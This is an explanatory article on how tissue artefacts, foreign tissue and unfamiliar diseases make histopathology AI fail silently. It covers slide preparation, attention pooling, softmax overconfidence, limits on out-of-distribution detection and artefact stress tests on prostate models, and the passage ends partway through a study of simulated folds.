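# How tissue artefacts and unfamiliar abnormalities cause histopathology AI to fail

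## How tissue becomes a digital slide and how an algorithm reads it

Histopathology is the diagnosis of disease from thin, stained slices of tissue. Pathologists have traditionally examined these slices on glass slides under a microscope. Many laboratories now also scan each complete slide to make a whole-slide image, a high-resolution digital image that a person can view on a screen and a program can analyse. These programs, nearly all of them neural networks, detect cancer, grade it, or separate normal biopsies from abnormal ones. Their accuracy approaches that of expert pathologists on many tasks, but it can drop sharply when a fold, a blur or a stray piece of tissue spoils the slide, when part of the specimen is left out of the analysis, or when the patient has a disease that the training data did not contain.

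Much of this trouble starts in the laboratory, before any algorithm runs. An artefact is a feature of the slide or scan that comes from handling, cutting, staining or scanning rather than from the patient's disease. Weng, Seper and colleagues (2024), in *GrandQC*, report multiple artefacts on virtually every slide that modern scanners digitise. A prostate needle biopsy, a thin cylinder of tissue taken to look for cancer, is a useful example because several of the best-documented algorithms analyse these biopsies.

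### From the patient to the glass

The instruments used to remove tissue can damage it. Forceps crush soft tissue and distort its cells. Electric scalpels and lasers burn the edges of the tissue they cut. According to *Basic Principles of Skin Biopsy Optimization in Dermatopathology* (2026), this heat can enlarge or stretch the nuclei of epithelial cells until they resemble a tumour. Core needle biopsies avoid heat damage but still squeeze the tissue.

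Tissue starts to degenerate once it loses its blood supply, so staff place it in a formaldehyde solution, which links its proteins together and hardens it. This step, called fixation, usually takes 24 to 48 hours, according to *The devil is in the details* (Kanwal, Pérez-Bueno and colleagues, 2022). Small biopsies can take far less time. The Oxford laboratory described in *Artificial Intelligence-Based Quality Assessment of Histopathology Whole-Slide Images within a Clinical Workflow* (Browning, Jesus and colleagues, 2024) requires at least two hours for pieces under 5 mm. Poor fixation degrades the shape of the cells and weakens the contrast between the dyes applied later. After fixation, alcohol replaces the water in the tissue, xylene replaces the alcohol, and paraffin wax replaces the xylene. Too long in alcohol shrinks the tissue, and too long in xylene makes it brittle enough to crumble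 when cut.

The tissue's orientation in the wax block also determines which plane is visible on the slide. In *Decoding (digital) histopathology*, a guide to pathology for computer scientists, Dammak, Caputo and colleagues (2026) point out that a structure lying at the wrong angle in the block may be missing from the final image.

A technician next cuts the block into slices 2 to 5 thousandths of a millimetre thick. A dull blade tears the slices, and a loose blade vibrates and leaves chatter, which Libre Pathology's *Histology artifacts* describes as fine parallel lines. If a slice is too thick, nuclei overlap and the stain looks too dark. The technician then floats the slices on a warm water bath to flatten them and lifts them onto glass. A slice may fold over during these steps. The fold is twice as thick as its surroundings and takes up more stain, so it appears in the image as a dark,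 sharply bounded band in which the nuclei of the two layers overlap.

Foreign cells can also reach the slide through the water bath. Textbook answers from Oxford University Press mention squames, flat surface cells that float on the water and come up with the section. Whole fragments of tissue from another specimen or patient, called contaminants or floaters, can end up on the slide too.

Unstained tissue is almost transparent. The routine stain, haematoxylin and eosin, turns nuclei blue-purple and most of the rest pink. Leftover wax causes blotches, and leftover xylene leaves pale, unstained areas. Even good staining varies with the stain's manufacturer, acidity and temperature, and with how long the tissue is stained, so the colours of the same disease differ somewhat between laboratories and from month to month within one laboratory.

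Finally, a thin cover glass goes over the tissue, held in place by a mounting medium that sets like glue. Air bubbles, dust and textile threads get trapped underneath. Tissue that sticks out beyond the glass looks dark and blurred.

### From glass to pixels

Many scanners first take a quick low-resolution picture to locate the tissue, then scan it at high resolution (*Improving the visualization and detection of tissue folds in whole slide images*, 2010). The first picture can miss pale tissue, especially fat. One scanner that Atallah, Toss and colleagues (2021) tested in *Potential quality pitfalls of digitalized whole slide image of breast pathology* has an adjustable threshold for what counts as specimen. At the sensitive setting, a slide took three to four minutes to scan and produced a file of about 1.7 gigabytes. A busy laboratory has reason to prefer the less sensitive setting, which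 took one to two minutes and produced an 800-megabyte file, but that scan left out most of the fat.

Parts of a scan can also be out of focus, because a high-magnification lens keeps only a shallow layer sharp and uneven tissue extends beyond it. An air bubble that a pathologist at the microscope would ignore makes the slide's surface uneven, and Atallah and colleagues found that the scan then tends to show out-of-focus tissue. According to *Preparing Data for Artificial Intelligence in Pathology with Clinical-Grade Performance* (2023), an algorithm may mistake blurred normal tissue for tumour. Scanning with more pixels does not correct the blur, because it only records the same blurred image in finer detail.

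Some scanners photograph the slide in tiles and stitch them together, which can leave a seam or cut a cell in two. Others scan in strips, which can leave bands. The image of a large specimen may exceed 100,000 pixels on each side and 10 gigabytes, so scanner software compresses it, commonly with JPEG, which discards fine detail. The software also stores the image as a pyramid of copies at several resolutions so that a viewer can zoom in and out.

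These defects change the pixels in different ways. Schömig-Markiefka, Pryalukhin and colleagues (2021), in *Quality control stress test for deep learning-based diagnostic model in digital pathology*, digitally reproduced a dozen artefacts and other image changes, all of which lowered the accuracy of a prostate-cancer model. Blur and compression alter every pixel in the affected area. A thread covers a strip of tissue and usually spoils the focus around it. Dust makes dark spots but has little effect on the focus. Grease from a fingerprint forms small transparent drops through which the tissue remains visible, and squamous cells are also largely transparent.

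How serious an artefact is depends partly on whether the slide's reader can get it fixed. Kanwal and colleagues sort artefacts by the stage at which they arise, and those from earlier stages are harder to fix. A new scan fixes a blur caused by the scanner and a new cover glass fixes a bubble, but crushed tissue may require another biopsy. A pathologist who cannot read a slide can usually have it remounted or ask for a fresh cut from the block. Dammak and colleagues observe that an algorithm typically cannot request a better sample, so an artefact that a laboratory could easily fix can cause the algorithm to fail.

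### From pixels to a result

The image is too large for a neural network to process at once, and most of it is empty glass. Almost all systems handle this in the same few steps. *The impact of tissue detection on diagnostic artificial intelligence algorithms* (Boman, Mulliqi and colleagues, 2025) gives the numbers for a system that assigns Gleason grades, the usual measure of how aggressive a prostate cancer looks.

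Tissue detection comes first. A program marks each pixel in a coarse copy of the image, at 8 micrometres per pixel, as tissue or background. The older method is thresholding. Boman and colleagues' version measures how abruptly brightness changes around each pixel, then uses a standard rule, Otsu's method, to pick the cut-off that best divides the pixels into two groups. Clean-up steps then fill small holes and remove thin objects, colours outside a set range and anything touching the border. These steps help remove dirt, but presumably they can also delete a thin or strangely stained sliver of tissue. Newer systems, including the alternative that Boman and colleagues tested, use a neural network instead.

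The program then divides the marked area into square patches small enough for the main network to process. In this system, each patch is 256 by 256 pixels at 1 micrometre per pixel, or about a quarter of a millimetre across. The program keeps only patches in which at least a tenth of the pixels count as tissue. It discards the rest, so if the first step marked a region containing cancer as background, no later step can find that cancer.

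An encoder, a network trained to summarise images, computes a list of numbers called features for each remaining patch. The encoder is increasingly a foundation model, a large network pretrained on many slides whose features can be used for many diagnostic tasks. The order of steps is the same with these models. *MOSAIC* (2026), which compares them, also segments the tissue first and extracts patches only inside the segmented region.

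A biopsy may yield hundreds of patches, and the pathologist wants one answer. Attention pooling combines them by a weighted average. If *h*₁ to *h*ₙ are the features of the *n* patches, the summary of the slide is

*z* = *a*₁*h*₁ + *a*₂*h*₂ + … + *a*ₙ*h*ₙ

where the weights *a* are positive, add up to 1, and come from a small network that learned them along with the diagnosis. Suppose that 5 patches out of 400 contain tumour. In a plain average they would contribute little more than one per cent of the result; learned weights can let them dominate it. The same arithmetic has a drawback, since any weight that goes to a fold or a speck of dirt is weight that the tumour patches lose.

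A last layer turns *z* into a score for each possible answer. Boman and colleagues run ten versions of their model three times each, on altered copies of the patches, and take the majority of the thirty grades. Other systems skip the pooling and classify every patch separately. Schömig-Markiefka and colleagues' model, for instance, labels each patch as glandular tissue, other benign tissue or tumour. In either design, the software can colour the patches by score or weight to make a heatmap over the slide. Colours based on attention weights show how much each patch contributed to the result, not the probability that it contains cancer.

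### Measuring the errors

In this invented example, a program gives each of nine slides a score between 0 and 1 and flags those that score 0.50 or more.

| Slide | True diagnosis | Score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Cancer | 0.95 | Cancer found |
| B | Cancer | 0.80 | Cancer found |
| C | Cancer | 0.60 | Cancer found |
| D | Cancer, under a fold | 0.03 | Cancer missed |
| E | Benign | 0.70 | False alarm |
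| F | Benign | 0.40 | Correctly passed |
| G | Benign | 0.30 | Correctly passed |
| H | Benign | 0.10 | Correctly passed |
| I | Benign | 0.05 | Correctly passed |

Sensitivity is the share of cancer slides that the program flags, here three out of four, or 75%. Specificity is the share of benign slides that it does not flag, here four out of five, or 80%. Both change with the threshold, but AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not. AUROC is the chance that a random cancer slide scores higher than a random benign one. Four cancer slides and five benign slides make 20 pairs. A and B each score higher than all five benign slides, C scores higher than four, and D scores higher than none, so the AUROC is 14/20, or 0.70. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

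Slide D has the lowest score in the table, so it looks like the safest of the nine cases to anyone who reads only the output. The laboratory could catch it only by lowering the threshold to 0.03, which would flag every slide. The result for D is a silent failure, meaning a wrong output with no sign that it is wrong. Weng and colleagues attribute such failures to the design of the algorithms, which usually have to choose among fixed classes with no option for "unknown".

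Summary figures can hide this in two ways. First, they give every error equal weight. Evans and Snead (2024) object to this in *Understanding the errors made by artificial intelligence algorithms in histopathology*: in a colon screening tool, a missed cancer and a missed patch of mild inflammation each count as one false negative. Second, summary figures cover only the slides included in the calculation. To compare grading accuracy fairly, Boman and colleagues excluded slides on which either of their detection methods had found no tissue, and reported those failures separately. A study that excluded such slides without reporting the failures would overstate how well its software performs.

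### Three situations behind a wrong answer

The simplest case is slide D, which shows a familiar disease under an artefact. The training data contained plenty of such cancers, but the fold, blur or bad stain has changed the pixels. *An international multi-institutional validation study of the algorithm for prostate cancer detection* (2023) found no type of growth common to the slides on which its algorithm had missed tumour. It noted only poor cutting and staining, along with mechanical damage, in at least some of the cases.

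Foreign tissue is a different problem because the image may be excellent. A fragment of another patient's bowel tumour on a prostate slide can be sharp, well stained and malignant, so the algorithm may correctly identify it as cancer and still be wrong about the patient. Software that checks for blur and folds would not flag the fragment.

An unfamiliar abnormality is a real change in the patient's tissue that was absent from the training data, or too rare in it for the algorithm to learn. Boman and colleagues excluded two groups of slides with rare prostate tumour variants that the Gleason system cannot grade. In a clinic, nobody removes such slides beforehand, and a grading model given one could assign only the ordinary grades.

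These situations can be hard to tell apart in practice. Weng and colleagues' artefact detector mistook melanin, the natural pigment in some melanomas, for air bubbles. They added pigmented melanomas to the training data but warn that very dark eye tumours may still cause the error. The reverse error, mistaking an artefact for disease, occurs when burnt cells are taken for a tumour.

### Why a miss is worse than a false alarm

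A false alarm puts a coloured mark on the screen, and the pathologist looks at the spot and overrules it. In *Clinical implementation of artificial-intelligence-assisted detection of breast cancer metastases* (2024), a single-centre trial on lymph nodes, the false alarms were mainly blood vessels, nerves and normal immune structures, which the pathologists recognised easily. They reviewed an average of ten or eleven marks per slide, which takes time, but false alarms rarely endanger the patient.

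When an algorithm misses a cancer, it does not highlight the area. This may do no harm if the pathologist reads the whole slide anyway, but a pathologist who mainly checks highlighted areas loses the one prompt that would have led them to correct the error. *Perineural invasion in solid tumors* (2026), a review of software that looks for cancer growing along nerves, makes the same point about confident false negatives. The danger grows as the software works more independently. In *Evaluating the pathological and clinical implications of errors*, Evans, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) studied a colon biopsy tool designed to report normal cases automatically, and they focused on its false negatives because these had the greatest potential for harm.

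Some of an algorithm's mistakes, however, come with low confidence scores. In *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* (2025), pathologists adopted the model's mistakes on six cases, some with artefacts or awkward cuts, and all six had low confidence scores. Some misses also do not harm the patient, because a prostate biopsy normally consists of several cores and another core may show the cancer. Evans and Snead cite a study of a commercial prostate tool that missed five cancerous cores. Four came from patients whose cancer showed in another core, and the fifth came from a patient already under surveillance for a small, known tumour. When a patient has only a single small biopsy with one focus of disease, there is no other sample that could show what the software missed.

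## Why an algorithm can be confidently wrong about tissue it has not learned

An algorithm can be confidently wrong even when every part works as intended. Most classifiers must choose from a fixed list of answers, and attention pooling can let a few odd patches outweigh the rest of a slide. A second program that looks for unfamiliar tissue can catch some of these errors, but any such program has mathematical limits on what it can guarantee.

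### From scores to probabilities

For each patch, the last layer of a classifier computes one number per class, called a score. Scores can be positive or negative and of any size. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities. If there are *m* classes with scores *s*₁ to *s*ₘ, the probability of class *k* is

*p*ₖ = exp(*s*ₖ) / [exp(*s*₁) + exp(*s*₂) + … + exp(*s*ₘ)]

where exp(*s*) means the number *e*, about 2.718, raised to the power *s*. The exponential makes every term positive, and dividing by the sum makes the probabilities add up to 1.

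Suppose a network sorts patches of prostate tissue into benign gland, stroma (the supporting tissue between glands) and carcinoma. It receives a patch of lymphoma, a white blood cell cancer that was not in its training data. The scores below are invented.

| Class | Score | exp(score) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign gland | 4 | 54.6 | 93.6% |
| Stroma | 0 | 1.0 | 1.7% |
| Carcinoma | 1 | 2.7 | 4.7% |

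The network gives the lymphoma patch a 94% probability of being benign. None of its three classes is correct, but softmax still divides all the probability among them. The least misleading output would be about a third for each class, but nothing in the network's training pushed it towards that output for lymphoma.

Softmax also discards the overall level of the scores. Subtracting 10 from each score in the table gives −6, −10 and −9 but leaves the probabilities unchanged. A patch that matches every class poorly can therefore get the same 94% probability as a patch that matches one class well.

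Developers can add a fourth class called "other". This helps with the kinds of tissue they collect as examples for that class, but a disease missing from those examples can still score highest as benign gland. Developers can instead give each class its own yes-or-no probability, so that all of them can be low at once. The network then no longer has to choose one of the classes, but its probabilities may still be high for tissue it has never processed.

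### Confidence far from the training data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that the confidence of a very common type of network eventually rises as images become less like its training data. These networks use rectified linear units (ReLU), components that leave positive numbers unchanged and replace negative numbers with zero.

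Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region every class score is a straight-line function of the input. Almost any input, multiplied by larger and larger numbers, eventually enters a region it never leaves. From then on, each score changes at a constant rate, so the fastest-rising score pulls further ahead and the network's confidence in that class approaches 100%. With two classes, a lead of 3 points gives a probability of 95%, and a lead of 6 points gives 99.8%. The proof assumes that no two classes have exactly the same rates of change within a region, and Hein and colleagues consider it hardly imaginable that a normally trained network would violate this condition.

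The theorem does not apply directly to images, because each pixel has a minimum and maximum brightness, which limits how far an image can be from the training data. In the same paper's experiments, one network had learned to sort small photographs into ten kinds of animals and vehicles. The probability it gave its top choice averaged 0.95 on new photographs of those ten kinds and between 0.74 and 0.80 on four sets of other pictures. This drop was too small to flag unfamiliar pictures reliably. A cut-off that accepted 95% of the familiar photographs would also have accepted between 67% and 78% of the unfamiliar pictures.

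Hein and colleagues then trained the network to spread its probability evenly over all ten classes whenever it received random noise. Its average confidence on pictures of house numbers fell from 0.80 to 0.26, but stayed at 0.76 on photographs in the same style as the training images, mostly of other objects. Lymphoma on a routinely stained slide shares its colours, magnification and general texture with the tissue around it, so it is probably more like this second set of photographs. These are old results on photographs, and the figures do not carry over to tissue, but they show that a network can become less confident on very unfamiliar images while remaining confident on moderately unfamiliar ones.

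### How one patch can change the result for a slide

A slide-level model adds a second calculation, attention pooling, in which patch *k* contributes its features *h*ₖ with a weight *a*ₖ. Ilse, Tomczak and Welling (2018), in *Attention-based Deep Multiple Instance Learning*, proposed computing the weights as

*a*ₖ = exp(*t*ₖ) / [exp(*t*₁) + exp(*t*₂) + … + exp(*t*ₙ)], with *t*ₖ = *w* · tanh(*V h*ₖ)

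Here *t*ₖ is the attention score of patch *k*. The model learns the table of numbers *V* and the list of numbers *w* during training, and tanh squeezes each value to between −1 and 1. Softmax then turns the scores into weights, this time across the patches of a slide instead of the possible diagnoses, so the weights add up to 1 even if no patch is relevant to the diagnosis.

In this method, each training slide has a single label, with no labels for individual patches. The network must learn from these slides which patches matter. If none of the slides contained bladder tissue, training never corrected the attention the network gives to it.

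In another invented example, a benign prostate biopsy has 100 patches, each with an attention score of 0 and a class score of −1. Positive class scores point towards cancer. With two classes, softmax reduces to 1 / [1 + exp(−*s*)], where *s* is the slide score, so a slide score of −1 gives a 27% probability of cancer. At a threshold of 50%, the model classifies the slide as benign.

Now a single foreign patch lands on the slide, with an attention score of 3 and a class score of 8. Each patient patch contributes exp(0) = 1 to the sum and the foreign patch contributes exp(3) = 20.1. Its weight is 20.1/120.1, or 17%, against less than 1% for any patient patch. The slide score becomes 0.833 × (−1) + 0.167 × 8, or about 0.5, and the probability of cancer rises to 62%. Under a plain average the foreign patch would have had 1% of the weight and the probability would have reached only 29%. (The example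 averages class scores instead of features. The two methods give the same result if the final layer only multiplies each feature by a fixed number and adds up the products, plus a constant.)

The same arithmetic can cause a model to miss a cancer. In an invented example, a slide has 95 benign patches with attention scores of 0 and class scores of −2, and 5 tumour patches with attention scores of 3 and class scores of 5. The tumour patches receive 51% of the attention weight, and the slide's predicted probability of cancer is 83%. If a fold crosses ten of the benign patches and raises their attention scores to 3, leaving the tumour patches unchanged, the tumour's share of the weight drops to 26%. The slide's predicted probability falls to 46%, and it is classified as benign.

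Either error requires the odd patches to have both a large weight and class scores that favour the wrong class. The large weight, at least, is realistic. In *Tissue contamination challenges the credibility of machine learning models*, Irmakci, Nateghi and colleagues (2023) report that contaminants received at least as much attention as the average patch of patient tissue.

### What artefacts do to the evidence

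An artefact can remove information, hide it, or create features that mislead. These effects enter the calculation at different points.

Information is lost when tissue tears away, when the scanner skips pale tissue, or when the tissue detector marks a region as background. If the five tumour patches in the last example drop out before pooling, the weights of the other 95 still add up to 1, and the slide scores 12%. Nothing in the result distinguishes this slide from a complete benign one, so only a separate check on how much tissue reached the algorithm could reveal the loss. Poor focus also removes information, because the scan does not capture the fine detail of the nuclei.

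A pen mark or a thread hides cells that are still on the glass. The algorithm usually still uses the patch, but the patch's features now describe the mark or thread as much as the tissue beneath it. For the algorithm, this may be as bad as losing the tissue, although the laboratory can often recover it.

Misleading features can cause an error even when all the patient's tissue remains visible. Irmakci and colleagues tested this by adding the features of foreign patches to those of the patient's slide, leaving every patient patch in place and unaltered. The model still had the information needed for the right diagnosis, so any new error came from the added tissue. Burnt nuclei that resemble a tumour mislead in the same way, but the heat also destroys the cells' original appearance. One artefact can have several effects. A fold, for example, hides part of the tissue and also produces a dark,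 crowded area that might pass for disease.

### Ambiguous images and missing knowledge

The probabilities in these examples do not distinguish two reasons for being unsure. The literature calls them aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty.

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the image. Suppose a few small, slightly irregular glands look the same whether they are benign or an early cancer, and half of all patches with this appearance are cancer. The correct output is then 50%, and more training would not improve on it. *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021) states that, in general, even the best possible classifier makes some errors if two classes overlap. Reducing this uncertainty takes new evidence about the patient, such as a deeper cut from the block or a special stain.

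Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in what the algorithm has learned. The lymphoma patch may be clear to a pathologist, and a network with a lymphoma class and enough training examples might classify it easily. The usual measure of confidence is the classifier's estimate of how often each diagnosis occurs among images that look like the present one. Zhang and colleagues point out that this frequency does not exist for an image that could never occur in the training population. The network still computes a number by extending its formulas beyond the data, and that number may be 50% or 94%.

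A probability close to 50% can therefore reflect either kind of uncertainty, and one close to 100% rules out neither. Checking the probabilities against true diagnoses on ordinary cases does not solve this, because a model can be right in 94% of the ordinary cases where it gives a probability of 94% and still assign 94% to every lymphoma. Conformal prediction, which returns a set of possible diagnoses with a stated error rate, has a similar limit because its standard guarantee covers only new cases from the same population as the cases used to set it up.

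The distinction is less clear with some artefacts. An out-of-focus patch is ambiguous to any reader because the detail is gone. If the training data contained only sharp patches, the network also has not learned what blurred tissue looks like, and it may give a confident answer where an experienced reader would decline to answer.

### Why no detector can guarantee to catch everything

Because the classifier's confidence is unreliable, developers add a detector that flags images with high anomaly scores. One design estimates how probable each image is among familiar images and flags the improbable ones. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, found that this approach can fail badly. Such models, trained on photographs of common objects such as dogs and trucks, assigned higher probabilities to pictures of house numbers than to the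 photographs.

Zhang and colleagues attribute such failures to estimation errors and show that these can be small. For example, a model might spread 99% of its probability evenly over a million equally likely familiar images, and mistakenly spread the remaining 1% evenly over 10,000 unfamiliar images that never occur in the familiar population. Each familiar image then gets a probability of 0.99 in a million, and each unfamiliar image gets one in a million. The model therefore ranks every unfamiliar image as more normal than every familiar one, even though it misplaced only 1% of the probability.

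Better estimation would fix that failure, but Zhang and colleagues prove that even a detector with a perfect model of the familiar images does no better than guessing against some kinds of unfamiliar image. The detector reduces each image to one score, and very different images can have the same score. In their example, the familiar data form a round cloud of points, dense in the middle and thin at the edges, and the score depends only on distance from the centre. The unfamiliar points have the same distribution of distances but all lie on one diagonal line. The difference would be obvious on a plot, but the scores have identical distributions, so a threshold that flags 5% of the familiar points also flags 5% of the unfamiliar ones. A different score would detect the line but miss other unfamiliar data. Similarly, a detector that scored tissue images only on sharpness would pass a perfectly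 focused image of a lymphoma.

The same paper also shows that every detector makes some errors if some unfamiliar images are of a kind that also occurs among the familiar ones. Such overlap is quite possible in pathology. A fragment of another patient's benign prostate may look just like the patient's own tissue, and a detector that works from the image alone could not then tell the two apart.

Both of these results concern a fixed score. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) asked whether a program could instead learn a good detector from familiar examples alone. "Learnable" here means that, as the number of training examples grows, the detector's expected error approaches the lowest that any detector of its type could reach, for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar images under consideration. In the extended version, *On the Learnability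 of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), they prove that this is impossible if all combinations are allowed. They also prove it impossible for many types of detector when the familiar and unfamiliar images never overlap. The 2024 paper extends the impossibility results to AUROC, so switching to that measure does not avoid the problem.

Even when familiar and unfamiliar tissue do not overlap in appearance, the training data do not show where familiar tissue ends. Suppose two laboratories have identical training slides, none of which shows a certain odd-looking inflamed gland. In one laboratory the gland is a harmless variant that turns up occasionally, while in the other it occurs only in a rare disease. A learning program would build the same detector in both laboratories, so the detector must be wrong about the gland in one of them. More slides would resolve the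 question for this gland, but any finite collection leaves it open for other appearances.

Some assumptions about the unfamiliar images make detection possible again. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) shows that detection is learnable if every unfamiliar image lies at least some known minimum distance from every familiar one. The method accepts an image if it is closer than that distance to some training example and flags it otherwise. Under this assumption, it never misses an unfamiliar image, and false alarms become rarer as the training examples fill in the range of familiar tissue. The number of examples needed depends on how varied the familiar tissue is, and it has a fixed upper limit only if that variety has a known bound. Assuming only that familiar and unfamiliar images don't overlap is not enough, even under the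 paper's looser definition of learning, which sets no such limit on the number of examples.

Nobody can check the minimum distance for diseases missing from the collection, and that distance also depends on how the software measures it. An encoder may give similar features to two tissues that a pathologist can tell apart at a glance, particularly if its training never required it to distinguish them.

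### What this means for a laboratory that knows its specimens

The theorems show that no detector can be guaranteed to catch every unfamiliar input. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect a universally working detector and that different settings need different ones. The theorems concern the worst case over a huge range of possible inputs, most of which no laboratory will ever receive, so they do not show that detectors perform badly in practice. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that existing detectors may do well on standard tests because real data are better behaved than the worst case. How often a given detector misses lymphoma in prostate biopsies can only be found by measurement.

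Laboratory staff also know which organ each specimen came from, how the surgeon took it and what other tissue they process on the same equipment. The theorems assume the detector has none of this information. Irmakci and colleagues describe how predictable some foreign tissue is. Needles that reach the prostate through the rectum can pick up fragments of large bowel, while those that pass through the skin behind the scrotum can pick up skin and fat. Some hospitals put umbilical cord in the same block as the placental membranes and others keep them apart, so a model trained at one hospital may first process images of cord at another.

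Developers can collect examples of such tissues and train a detector to separate them from the expected specimen. This turns an open-ended problem into ordinary classification, for which there is no comparable impossibility result. Statistical theory also supports this approach. If the unfamiliar source is known, the best test compares how probable an image is under that source with how probable it is under the familiar one, although Zhang and colleagues note that the advantage depends on specifying the source correctly. Zhang (2022) argues in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* that some successful detectors already compare two datasets, even though their designers present them differently. These detectors therefore rely on an assumption about which unfamiliar images may arrive.

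The list of expected tissues can go out of date. Over the past decade, many hospitals have switched from taking prostate biopsies through the rectum to taking them through the skin, so a detector prepared for bowel fragments would now be prepared for the wrong contaminant. A laboratory that changes its procedures has reason to test the detector again.

Knowing the specimen type helps much less with rare disease. The label "prostate biopsy" makes placenta very unlikely, but it does not exclude lymphoma, a metastasis from another organ or a tumour variant that the laboratory sees once in several years. Developers can add the rare diagnoses for which they have slides. For the rest, they have to assume that the disease will look different enough from the training tissue for the detector to flag it, but an early or subtle case may not look different enough.

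## Experiments that add artefacts or foreign tissue to slides

Slides with artefacts often differ from clean slides in other ways. A laboratory that produces more folds may also see older patients or harder cases, so lower accuracy on its slides does not show how much accuracy was lost because of the folds. Several research groups have avoided this problem by using software to add artefacts to slide images. They run the algorithm on the same tissue with and without the artefact, so any difference in the answer must come from the addition. The drawback is that a simulated artefact may not closely resemble a real one, depending on how it was made.

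### A prostate cancer model under twelve conditions

Schömig-Markiefka and colleagues ran the broadest of these tests on their prostate cancer model, which separately classifies patches about 0.15 mm across. They trained it on about 1.5 million patches from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public archive of tumour slides, and it was more than 98% accurate on slides from other sources.

The test used six datasets from four institutions. One, the control, contained patches from the model's training data. Three came from the same 51 slides, scanned on different machines. Each dataset had 120,000 patches: 50,000 of tumour, 50,000 of benign glands and 20,000 of other benign tissue such as fat, muscle and nerves.

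The team altered every patch in twelve ways, one at a time. They recalculated the pixels to add blur, compression and distortion and to change the brightness, contrast and staining. They added threads, dark spots, squamous cells and fingerprints by cutting real examples out of routine slides and laying them over the tissue. They also flipped and rotated the patches, which adds no artefact.

They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged patches that are tumour) and recall (another name for sensitivity). F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and a perfect score is 1.

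| Condition | Effect on the model |
|---|---|
| Blur, mildest level | 372 of 50,000 tumour patches missed (0.7%) |
| Blur, second level | 2,476 of 50,000 tumour patches missed (4.95%); steadily worse at the fourteen stronger levels |
| Thread over the tissue | F1 down to 0.92 |
| Stretched or squeezed tissue | F1 between 0.959 and 0.980 |
| JPEG compression | Slight loss from a quality setting of 75; F1 still above 0.95 at 15, then a sudden fall |
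| Rotation | F1 above 0.976 |
| Flip | F1 above 0.98 |
| Greasy fingerprint | F1 below 0.98, but still high |
| Squamous cells | Small loss from one cluster, more from two or three |
| Dark spots | Loss grew with the number of spots and was worst for the largest type |
| Brightness and contrast | Some loss even from small changes |
| Staining | Substantial loss with stains that look poor to the eye |

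An F1 of 0.92 could mean that the model missed 8% of the tumour patches and raised an equal number of false alarms, or that it missed about 15% and raised none.

The blur results are worrying because pathologists still find the two mildest levels tolerable. Professional guidelines set no numerical limit on blur and let the pathologist decide whether an image is sharp enough, so a slide can pass that check and still be blurred enough for the model to miss one tumour patch in twenty. The 372 errors at the mildest level are harder to interpret, because Schömig-Markiefka and colleagues describe that blur as a filter one pixel wide, which, taken literally, would leave the image unchanged. Either they meant some other measure of the filter's size, or the errors arose elsewhere in the processing.

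By contrast, JPEG compression had little effect on the model across most of the wide range of quality settings at which people do not notice it. The paper nevertheless advises against any setting below 80, its reference setting. This is a cautious rule, since the measured losses just below 80 were slight, but laboratories can adopt it because they fully control the setting.

### What a changed patch means

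The team kept only patches that the model had already classified correctly, so every dataset scored exactly 1.0 before they added anything. The score could only fall from there, because the test cannot count patches that an artefact might have moved from the wrong class to the right one. It also leaves out the hardest patches for the model. An F1 of 0.92 with added threads is therefore not the accuracy to expect on slides with threads, because it measures only how many correct classifications the threads overturned.

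Flipping and rotating the images also lowered F1, by up to about 0.02, even though tissue on a slide has no top or bottom and its orientation wouldn't change a pathologist's diagnosis. The second level of blur caused the model to miss 4.95% of the tumour patches. If it caused no false alarms, F1 would be about 0.975, close to the worst result for rotation. Some of the loss in every row of the table presumably comes from borderline patches that the model would misclassify after almost any change to the image.

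The study also did not calculate results for whole slides, where a few misclassified patches may not change the diagnosis. Most tumours cover many patches, and if an artefact makes the model miss 5% of the 40 tumour patches in a biopsy, 38 remain. The study may overstate the effect of threads because it added one to every patch, whereas a real thread crosses only a few. However, it may understate the combined effect of artefacts because it tested them one at a time, and real slides often have several.

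Small tumours are the exception. When a pathologist examined the tumour patches that moderate blur caused the AI to miss, many contained a single cancerous gland or less. Others showed well-differentiated cancer, which looks much like benign tissue. If a biopsy's only cancer is a few such glands, one blurred area could cover them all, leaving no sharp tumour patches for the AI to detect.

The model misclassified benign patches for similar reasons. Under some conditions, the three datasets from the same 51 slides had up to four times as many false alarms as two of the other datasets. Their benign patches came from right beside tumours and often contained precancerous changes. Even before the team added anything, the model gave these patches an average tumour probability of 3% to 5%, compared with about 2% for benign patches from another hospital. The model was far more stable on fat, muscle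 and nerves, mistaking only 0.69% of these patches for tumour at the most extreme compression and fewer than 0.08% under every other condition.

The team also mapped which parts of a patch influenced the model's answer. Spots, threads, fingerprints and squamous cells mostly covered up useful features, and the model did not treat them as evidence. Distortion and staining shifted its focus to different parts of the tissue, which suggests that they create misleading features. Distortion also produced the most false alarms. Across all conditions, missed tumours slightly outnumbered false alarms.

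### Folds and tears

Schömig-Markiefka and colleagues left out folds because they are difficult to simulate. In *Stress Testing Pathology Models with Generated Artifacts* (2021), Wang, Kaplan and colleagues simulated folds, tears, bubbles, marker lines, uneven lighting, uneven cutting and altered staining. To make a fold, their software draws a curved path across the image, copies a strip of nearby tissue, blurs it slightly and multiplies its pixel values by those of the tissue under the path. This darkens the strip, and the software repeats the step because a fold adds two layers of tissue to the one already there. The method relies on neighbouring tissue looking much the same, which would be least true at the edge of a tumour.

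The team tested two models. One sorts lung tissue into normal tissue, adenocarcinoma and squamous cell carcinoma, and the other labels each pixel of a kidney biopsy as one of six kinds of structure. In some runs the team altered a proportion of the patches, from 10% upwards, to imitate how often each artefact might occur, and in others they altered every patch.

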